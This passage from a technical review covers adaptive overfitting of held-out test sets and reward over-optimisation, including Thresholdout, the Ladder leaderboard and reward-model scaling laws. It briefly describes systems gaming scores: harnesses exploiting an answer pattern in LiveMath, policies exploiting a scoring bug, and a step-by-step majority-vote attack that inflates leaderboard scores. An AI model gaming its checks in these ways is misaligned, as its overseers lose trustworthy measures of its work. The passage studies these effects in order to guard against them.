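Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With k = 1,000 classifiers, n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 2.3 percentage points. So with probability at least 95 per cent, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values, including the score of whichever classifier scores highest. For a single classifier ε is 1.4 points, and for a million it is 3.0. It grows this slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm.

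### When earlier scores shape the next candidate

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit predicted labels for a set of examples and receive a score. They describe an attack that raises the score without learning anything about the task. Suppose there are two classes and the true labels are coin flips, so that no classifier has a true accuracy other than 50 per cent. A slightly strengthened version of the attack has three steps:

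1. Submit k random labelings and record their scores.
2. Flip every label in each labeling that scored below half. A labeling that scored 49.6 per cent now scores 50.4.
3. For each example, take the majority label among the k labelings, and submit the result.

With n = 10,000, the score of a random labeling has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. After the flips, the labelings score about 0.4 points above 50 per cent on average, so each of the 1,000 votes on a held-out example is correct with probability of about 0.504. The expected number of correct votes is 504, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority vote is therefore correct on about 60 per cent of the held-out set, although its true accuracy is still 50 per cent.

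Blum and Hardt's own version discards the labelings that score below half instead of flipping them. This leaves about half as many votes and gives a final score of about 57 per cent. They prove that the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). With flipping, it is about (1/π)√(k/n) when k is much smaller than n. For fixed candidates, the error grows only as √(log k / n). The table compares the two for n = 10,000.

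| Scores received | Error bound for fixed candidates (95% confidence) | Inflation from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |
| 100,000 | 2.8 points | 49 points |

Only the last submission, the majority vote, depends on earlier scores. The union bound covers all the random labelings because the contestant could have written them down in advance, but it doesn't cover the majority vote, which depends on the scores. Rounding the scores prevents the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded to 0.00001.

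Nobody submits random labelings in ordinary research, and real benchmarks have fared better than this worst case, but a conventional workflow can also inflate held-out scores. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes that were random noise unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. A classifier based on a vote of the 500 strongest attributes scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the same held-out set to select the attributes and to test the classifier built from them.

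### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the searcher and the held-out set. The searcher can examine the training set freely but can learn about the held-out set only by submitting queries. A query assigns each example a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a given classifier labels the example correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The operator sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For each query, Thresholdout does the following:

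1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the gap between the two averages with the result.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the gap is above the noisy threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and it reduces the budget by one.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

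Suppose the threshold is 0.04. For a classifier with a training accuracy of 0.81 and a held-out accuracy of 0.80, the searcher will almost always get the answer 0.81, and learns only that the two figures roughly agree. A classifier with a training accuracy of 0.95 and a held-out accuracy of 0.80 has overfitted, and the answer might be 0.803. The searcher then learns something about the held-out set, so the query uses up one unit of the budget.

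Thresholdout does not give the majority vote an inflated score. Suppose each random labeling also covers the training examples. Its accuracy is then close to 50 per cent on both sets, so Thresholdout returns the training figure. The searcher flips and combines the labelings according to these training scores. The majority vote then scores about 60 per cent on the training set but 50 per cent on the held-out set. That gap exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout returns a figure near 50 per cent.

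In Dwork and colleagues' simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63 per cent. In another version, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The procedure can therefore block spurious patterns without hiding real ones, at least in data this simple.

### Why limiting each example's influence works

The proof for Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a condition developed to protect individuals' records. A randomised procedure satisfies it with parameter λ if replacing any one example in the data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^λ. When λ is small, no single example has much influence on the answers.

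A short argument connects this to overfitting. Suppose a search chooses a classifier using only answers that satisfy the condition. Pick one held-out example x, and imagine rerunning the search with a fresh example in its place. The probability of ending up with any particular classifier changes by a factor of at most e^λ. But x played no part in the rerun, so the classifier from the rerun does as well on x, on average, as on any new example. The classifier from the original run can therefore have an expected score on x at most e^λ times higher. This holds for every held-out example, so

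expected held-out score ≤ e^λ × expected true score.

With λ = 0.01, the expected inflation is at most about one percentage point, however the search used the answers. Some experts already knew this bound on the average. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proved the stronger result that the held-out score is close to the true score with high probability. A search that makes thousands of queries needs this stronger result because all the answers must be accurate simultaneously.

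Two properties of differential privacy make it suitable for a search whose behaviour nobody can predict. First, anything the searcher computes from private answers, including the next query, satisfies the same privacy condition. Second, the total privacy loss has a known bound. If each of k answers has privacy parameter λ, together they have parameter at most kλ, or roughly √k·λ if the guarantee may fail with a tiny probability.

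Noise is what makes an answer private. Replacing one example changes an average over n examples by at most 1/n, so noise of typical size σ gives an answer with λ = 1/(σn). For k answers the total is roughly √k/(σn). If the noise and the total privacy loss are both to stay near the permitted error ε, the held-out set needs about √k/ε² examples, ignoring logarithms. The number of queries can therefore grow with n². If the search receives exact averages instead, the majority vote limits the number to about n. (The sample size that Dwork and colleagues proved sufficient in *Preserving Statistical Validity* depends on the error slightly less favourably, as ε^(−5/2).)

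Thresholdout goes further because queries that pass the comparison use up almost none of this allowance. Its cost depends mainly on the budget B, the number of times it can report overfitting. The sample size that suffices for k queries is of order

(ln(k/δ)/ε²) × min{ B, √(B ln(ln(k/δ)/ε)) }.

The first factor is the sample size needed for k fixed candidates, and the second is how many times larger the sample must be when the candidates are chosen adaptively. The number of queries can be exponential in n as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n².

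The constants hidden in this formula are very large. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 answers that are all within five percentage points of the truth with probability 95 per cent, and allows ten reports of overfitting. The conditions in the proof then require about 69 million held-out examples, whereas the union bound requires about 2,100 for 1,000 fixed candidates. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their simulation. The theorem shows how the required number of examples grows, but it gives no useful guarantee for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

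The budget can also run out quickly. Many neural networks label almost all their training examples correctly, so the gap between training and held-out accuracy is large for nearly every candidate, and nearly every query would use up a unit of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if some other estimate replaces the training average, so an operator could compare the held-out average with the score on a second set of unseen examples.

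### Counting the possible answers

Another way to prevent overfitting is to limit how many different sequences of answers the searcher could receive. If the search program and its random choices are fixed, its next candidate depends only on the answers so far. With M possible sequences of answers, the program can reach at most M different candidates. In principle, a researcher could list them all before seeing the held-out data, so the union bound applies to that list. Dwork and colleagues call this the description-length approach, since log₂ M is the number of bits needed to describe the answers. Bertran and colleagues have since applied the idea to language-model agents.

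Suppose each of k queries returns one bit, such as whether a labeling scored above half. There are 2^k possible sequences, so the error bound for the next candidate is

ε = √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the bound is 18.7 percentage points. The majority vote uses exactly this information and inflates the score by 10 points, so the bound is within a factor of two of what an attacker can achieve. A guarantee that holds for many more queries therefore requires answers that carry less than one bit each on average, which is possible if most answers are predictable.

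The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's design for a competition leaderboard, achieves this by rarely changing the displayed score. It computes each new submission's error rate on the held-out set. If that rate is lower than the best one displayed so far by more than a preset step size η, the Ladder displays the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With η = 0.01 and a displayed error of 20 per cent, a submission with an error of 19.4 per cent and one with an error of 35 per cent would both be shown 20 per cent.

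Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, the displayed figure can improve only about 1/η times. A list of which submissions improved it, with the new figure each time, is enough to describe every answer. This list takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits, far fewer than k if most submissions fail to improve the figure. A union bound over all such sequences gives an error of about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)), and rounding and ignoring small improvements add another η. A larger step η reduces the first error and increases the second. The total error is smallest when η is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and it is then of the same order.

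This error is the difference between the displayed figure and the true error rate of the best submission so far. The Ladder gives no estimate for the other submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can have an error below order √(log k / n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance. They leave open whether a better design could close the gap between the two rates.

For n = 10,000 held-out examples and k = 1,000 submissions, the inequality in the Ladder's proof bounds the error at about 16 percentage points with the best choice of step. The majority vote inflates the score by only 10 points on an unprotected leaderboard of that size, so the bound is too loose to be useful there. It becomes useful for longer searches. After a million submissions the bound is still about 19 points, whereas a majority vote over a million random labelings on an unprotected leaderboard would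 reproduce the held-out labels almost perfectly.

In practice the Ladder does much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that chooses its own step size, displaying a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They used 4,000 held-out labels and a variant of the majority-vote attack designed to work well against the Ladder. The displayed score stayed within the range expected by luck alone for the best of k random labelings. An ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased under the standard attack.

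"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also recalculated the rankings for a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions. Only a few places changed among the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already reliable, but it does not test again whether the Ladder protects against overfitting.

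A contestant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder, because each account receives its own sequence of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with M accounts, an error of ε requires on the order of M/ε³ held-out examples, up to logarithmic factors. The same would apply to an automated search in which many parallel agents pool their results. If all the agents shared one Ladder, they would count as a single account.

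In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) split the data into two parts. A scientist explores one part freely and proposes hypotheses. A test on the other part reports only whether each hypothesis passed, without a p-value or any other sign of how close it came. The scientist stops after a small number of passes, c, or after s tests in total. If a false hypothesis passes any single test chosen in advance with probability at most p, the probability of ever accepting a false one is at most s^c·p.

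The case c = 1 shows why this works. Until the first pass, every answer has been "fail". The scientist could have listed all the hypotheses without consulting the held-out data, by assuming that each one would fail, so the sequence was effectively fixed in advance. With c = 1, the bound is exactly the union bound for s fixed hypotheses. Nakkiran and Błasiok note that writing out the list would often be impractical, because devising hypotheses takes a lot of work and nobody knows how many the search will need.

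Suppose each hypothesis states that a classifier's true accuracy exceeds 80 per cent, and the test requires a held-out accuracy above 85 per cent. To run up to 1,000 tests with a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false hypothesis, the held-out set needs about 2,000 examples if the search stops at the first pass, and about 4,700 if it stops at the third. This suits a scientist looking for a few discoveries, but a search that builds on a long series of small improvements has a pass for each one. By the same formula, 100 passes in 1,000 tests would require about 139,000 examples.

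Nakkiran and Błasiok argue that Thresholdout suits their setting poorly because free exploration produces many hypotheses that fit only the exploration data, and each of these would use up budget. They don't claim technical novelty. Dwork and colleagues had already described SparseValidate, which is nearly the mirror image of theirs, since it permits many validations as long as few of them fail. Neither procedure accurately scores the winning hypothesis, so Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another held-out set to do so.

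### How many queries any method can answer

Adding noise to preserve differential privacy lets a held-out set of n examples accurately answer about n² adaptively chosen queries. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better against an adversary who knows the true distribution, as Hardt and Ullman showed in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (2014) and Steinke and Ullman showed in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014).

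*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such proofs use encryption. The adversary gives every possible example its own secret key and uses that key to encrypt each query's value on the example. The answering algorithm holds keys only for the n examples in its sample, so it can read the query's values only on those examples. It therefore cannot tell whether those values are typical of the whole distribution or peculiar to its sample. The answers gradually reveal which examples are in the sample, and the adversary then asks a query whose average on the sample is far from its true average.

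Real searches use no secret keys, but according to Cohen and colleagues, Nissim and others (2023) proved a limit of about n² queries even when one party chooses the distribution and another, without the first party's secrets, chooses the queries. For 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million, so a search that makes a few hundred queries is far below the limit. For searches of that length, the large constants in the positive theorems are a more serious obstacle than the hardness results.

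The n² limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because it doesn't answer every query. Methods that answer every query can also exceed the limit if they are allowed an enormous running time and the set of possible examples is not too large. The algorithm in *Preserving Statistical Validity* can answer nearly exponentially many queries, but its running time grows with the number of possible examples, which is 2^10,000 for black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels. Cohen and colleagues report that Lyu and Talwar (2025) proved that the best known bound for such slow methods is tight.

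Cohen and colleagues prove that any method without randomness can fail after about n log n queries if the adversary has unlimited computing power. The adversary keeps a list of every data set consistent with the answers so far and simulates how the method would respond to each possible query on each data set. It then chooses a query for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the list. After about n log n such queries it has identified the data, unless the method has already given a wrong answer. No real search could carry out this simulation. Against an adversary with realistic computing power, a pseudorandom generator can replace true randomness and the limit returns to about n², so the result doesn't mean that a leaderboard needs a physical source of random numbers.

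The number of rounds of adaptivity, meaning the length of the longest chain of queries that each depend on earlier answers, often matters more than the number of queries. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the best way to prevent overfitting depends largely on the number of rounds. If there are few, data splitting or Thresholdout can achieve a low error. The majority vote has two rounds, since the random labelings do not depend on each other. An operator could score the labelings on 5,000 examples and the final vote on the other 5,000. By the union bound, every score would then be accurate to within 3.3 percentage points. For a search that runs ten batches of 100 candidates, scoring each batch on a fresh set of 1,000 examples gives a bound of 7.3 points. If each of the 1,000 candidates depends on the previous one, splitting leaves only ten examples per candidate,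 and the scores are almost useless.

### What the guarantees assume

Most of these results assume that the held-out examples are independent draws from one distribution, but held-out data often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several photographs of one street. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies examples that may depend on each other. It considers only queries whose average on a fresh data set would be close to the true average, as it would be with independent data. If the list of such queries is fixed in advance, their averages on the held-out data answer them accurately.

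If the queries are adaptive, however, any method that answers by adding noise to the average can fail after about n queries, compared with n² for independent examples. The proof uses a data set with relatively few distinct examples, each repeated many times. Every query concerns only one small group of possible examples, which keeps the query's average stable, but the answers gradually reveal which example from each group is present. The proof covers only noise-adding methods, so other methods might still do better. The paper also gives a simplified analysis of an existing noise-adding algorithm that handles about n queries, so the limit is nearly exact for this class of methods.

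The guarantees also require that the search learn about the held-out data only through the protected answers. This condition fails if an agent can open the file of held-out labels, or if a language model saw the held-out questions during its original training. The guarantees also don't cover the method that Ren and colleagues use to reweight training examples, because it passes exact gradients from the clean images to the training process, and these contain far more information than a noisy average or a single bit.

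Even if both conditions hold, the theorems protect only against sampling overfit. The harnesses that exploited the answer pattern in LiveMath would pass Thresholdout. A scoring script that gives every submission full marks would also pass, since the training, held-out and true averages would all be 100 per cent.

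## Theory of why optimised scores stop tracking their goal

Discussions of how an optimised score relates to its goal usually start with Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four variants, and each can affect a held-out score:

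- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high value also chooses favourable noise. In a held-out score the noise comes from the particular items in the search set, and the result is sampling overfit.
- **Extremal.** The proxy and the goal go together over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Among harnesses that solve 50 to 70 per cent of a set of problems, the higher scorers are probably better at the problems. A harness that scores 99 per cent may owe its score to a bug in the marking script.
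- **Causal.** Someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. If an outer loop trains a model to follow one benchmark's answer format, the score rises, but it then predicts performance elsewhere less well than before.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with its own aims responds to the proxy. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A contestant who wants a leaderboard prize, and does not care whether the classifier works, is in a similar position.

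The regressional and extremal effects can occur even when a search only picks from finished candidates. The causal effect needs an intervention, so it enters once the search edits candidates to raise their scores. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Keeping the regressional effect separate is still useful in practice because a larger search set reduces it.

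### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

In the earlier example of sixteen recipes with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, luck made the top-scoring one look about two points better than it was. With 1,000 such recipes, again scored on 1,000 items with independent errors, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard errors above the true accuracy, which puts it at about 84 per cent.

*GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) derives an upper bound on this kind of optimism. If the noise in each score has scale s, the best of M scores is on average at most s√(2 ln M) better than the best true value, which comes to 4.7 points here. The paper describes this as a minimum rate of growth, but the derivation gives a maximum. Every evaluation on the search set counts towards M, so a researcher who trains 20 networks, checks each one after every one of 50 passes through the data, and keeps the best checkpoint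 has chosen among 1,000 scores. The bound assumes that no candidate depends on earlier scores. Adaptive reuse can exceed it, as the majority-vote attack does.

In a real search some candidates are better than others, so part of an apparent lead is genuine. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected share:

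expected true lead = apparent lead × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If true accuracy varies among candidates with a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the fraction of a candidate's score advantage that reflects true accuracy is, on average, 1 / (1 + 1.6), or 0.385. A candidate that scores 5 points above the average is therefore expected to have a true accuracy about 1.9 points above the average. The table applies the same model to the top scorer among 1,000 candidates.

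| Held-out items | Noise (standard deviation) | Apparent lead of the top scorer | Its expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 points | 8.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

Even with 250 items, the top scorer has the highest expected quality of any candidate, although its score is badly inflated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. The correction can also change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate that leads by 5 points on 250 items has an expected true lead of only 0.7 points, whereas one that leads by 4 points on 1,000 items has an expected true lead of 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant are still right that the effect is unavoidable,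 because no correction can recover better candidates that the search passed over due to noise.

The bias is smaller when the candidates' errors are correlated. Candidates in a search are often variations on one recipe and fail on many of the same items. If the held-out items happen to be hard for that recipe, all the scores fall together, which doesn't help any candidate win. Only the part of the noise that differs between candidates can affect the choice. When every pair of scores has an error correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of that part is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total noise, and the expected bias shrinks by the same factor.

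When two candidates each have 80 per cent accuracy and independent errors, exactly one of them will be right on 32 per cent of the items. If that happens on only 8 per cent of the items, then ρ = 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75, and the bias in the first example falls from 4.1 points to about 2. In the second example, a 5-point lead over the average candidate is then worth 3.6 points instead of 1.9.

### When two measures can disagree

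Collecting more items does not change what they measure. Pintelas and Livieris analyse a simple case, in which classes occur in different proportions in the search set and in later use. Suppose a rare class makes up 10 per cent of the search set but 30 per cent of real cases, and a search compares two classifiers:

| | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class | Expected error on the search set | Expected error in use |
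|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40% | 10% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| Classifier B | 60% | 6% | 11.4% | 22.2% |

The search will choose B, which performs worse in use. A search set a hundred times larger would only make it choose B more reliably.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this kind of disagreement into a formal definition. A policy is a rule by which a system chooses its actions, and J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

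J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its owner values all three equally. If the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. If it gets a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. When the rooms differ in value, equal rewards can be hackable or unhackable. They are unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. They are hackable if the last room is worth 3 instead, because cleaning the first two rooms earns more reward than cleaning the last one alone but is worth only 2.5.

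For most policy sets, the main theorem rules out making an unhackable proxy by leaving out only minor details. If the set contains some policy and every sufficiently small variation of it, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Limiting the set to policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum does not help, because the limited set still contains small variations.

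This happens because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. When two sums have different weights, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The same applies to the classifiers. The search set weights rare-class error by 0.1 and common-class error by 0.9, while the weights in real use are 0.3 and 0.7. Any change that raises the rare-class error by between 2.3 and 9 times as much as it lowers the common-class error will therefore improve the score but make the classifier worse in real use. This range narrows as the search set's proportions move closer to those in real use, but it disappears only when they match.

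The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, and for any true reward, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A search over a fixed list of candidates could therefore have a safe but imperfect score, although this result does not guarantee that any particular score is safe.

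Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts every disagreement, even a tiny one that a search is unlikely to encounter. They say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, so the theorem alone does not predict failure in a given experiment.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a practitioner would notice. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, as average traffic speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition, calling the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, a search has hacked the score if it leaves the system worse on the real goal than it was at the start, but not if it gains ten points on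 its search set and only one on the real goal.

### Measured over-optimisation

Measuring how far a proxy can be trusted requires knowing the true reward throughout the optimisation. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. This "gold" model had six billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

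They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to earn a higher proxy score. They measured distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward followed these curves:

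best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. As distance increases, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals 1.0. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and with 60,000 responses the gold reward falls to 0.93. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, so its fit above n = 1,000 was a prediction.

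Normally distributed, independent noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. Under the formula for expected true lead, the gold reward still grows with such noise, only more slowly than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy gives high scores to answers far longer than any reader wants.

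Larger proxies delayed the decline and raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted little better than chance, and adding data beyond that point improved the results. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback as the language model changes should help too. If the constants stay the same in each round and distances add up, k rounds raise the final gold reward by βd ln k. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. This calculation extrapolates from the curves, and Gao and colleagues did not test repeated retraining.

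Later studies find the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalising long answers did not remove the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

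The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

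σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from the same arithmetic as the best of 1,000 candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the optimiser can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM draws. It follows that moving further than K ≈ ln(pM) from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The ceiling also rises very slowly with data. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent.

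Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks with noise-free training labels, and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. It fit clearly better than curves in M and √M, but for the smallest proxy the data did not show whether it fit better than a curve in ln M.

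They chose the best n for each proxy on the same 128 prompts they used to report the peak, so the reported peaks are slightly too high. They also had no human preferences and, unlike Gao and colleagues, did not train a language model against the proxies. The formula describes the best achievable gain, which levels off, but not the later fall, which depends on how the proxy fails.

### Why a penalty on distance may not help

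Over-optimisation gets worse as the model moves further from its starting point, so a natural remedy is to penalise that distance. Training then maximises E[U] − β·KL, where U is the proxy reward, KL is the divergence from the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

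*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty on divergence from the starting model can fail completely. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If it is, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence, but no more true value than the starting model.

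Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t³. The starting model then produces an error above 10,000 once in a trillion responses. A new policy that produces such errors once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average error by 15 with a divergence from the starting model of about 0.02. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003. The penalty for divergence becomes negligible while the reward stays the same, and the average true value hardly moves because nearly all the responses are unchanged. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 15²/2 = 112.5.

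The theorem proves that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find them, and they think a different outcome is more likely in ordinary training. They also prove that, even without the penalty, keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold brings no lasting gain in true value if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) goes further, showing that when the error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

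Real reward models seem less dangerous in this respect. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a seven-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a language model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for unusual texts with very high scores. If the language model produced the highest-scoring of these 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13.

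If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value is unbounded, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true value, and they give an example of how this can cause a decline. In their example, the true value has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, those with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every true value, so the proxy looks unbiased. But extremely high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for such scores yields an average true value of zero.

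A held-out accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its error is bounded and the catastrophic result does not apply. Losses and financial returns have no such limit. Optimising a bounded score can still strongly favour solutions that exploit a scoring fault. Suppose normal solutions score 0.8, and one solution in a million triggers a scoring bug and gets 1.0. The policy that maximises the penalised score weights each solution by exp(score/β). About 2 per cent of its solutions use the bug when β = 0.02, and more than 99 per cent do when β = 0.01.

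### When a separate check reveals the fault

Which false gains a held-out test exposes depends on how it differs from the search set, though machine-learning researchers often argue that it will expose any false gain and so protect them from Goodhart's law. Suppose a search gains six points on its search set, of which one comes from a real improvement, three from a habit of the question writers, and two from luck with that sample. The expected gain is four points on new questions by the same writers, but only one on equally good questions by people without the habit.

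The first check doesn't reveal the effect of the writers' habit, just as the LiveMath test questions didn't reveal the answer pattern. Using the same scorer for training and testing causes the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Optimising against it would encourage apologies, and the same model would still score them highly on new prompts, however many were tested.

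Gao and colleagues could see the decline because they used a different model, the gold model, as a check. They had also set aside a tenth of their 100,000 comparisons to test the proxies, but accuracy on comparisons from one source does not show how a proxy will score the unusual responses that optimisation produces. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several evaluations that distinguish a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons from the performance of systems trained on it. If the gold model's scores differ from what people want, a policy can score well on it without doing what people want. Gao and colleagues list this as a source of over-optimisation that their experiment leaves out.

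A check with different question writers, formats and scoring methods can therefore expose more kinds of fault, but its results are harder to interpret. The optimised system may score lower simply because the questions are harder. Researchers can test for this by running the starting system on the same questions. Harder questions will usually lower both systems' scores, whereas removing a pattern that the optimised system had learned to exploit will mainly reduce its lead over the starting system.

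## Retrospective studies of heavily reused benchmarks

In theory, a held-out score can become badly wrong after a few thousand adaptive queries. Public benchmarks give some evidence of whether this happens in practice, because thousands of researchers have spent years using the same few test sets to search for better models.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

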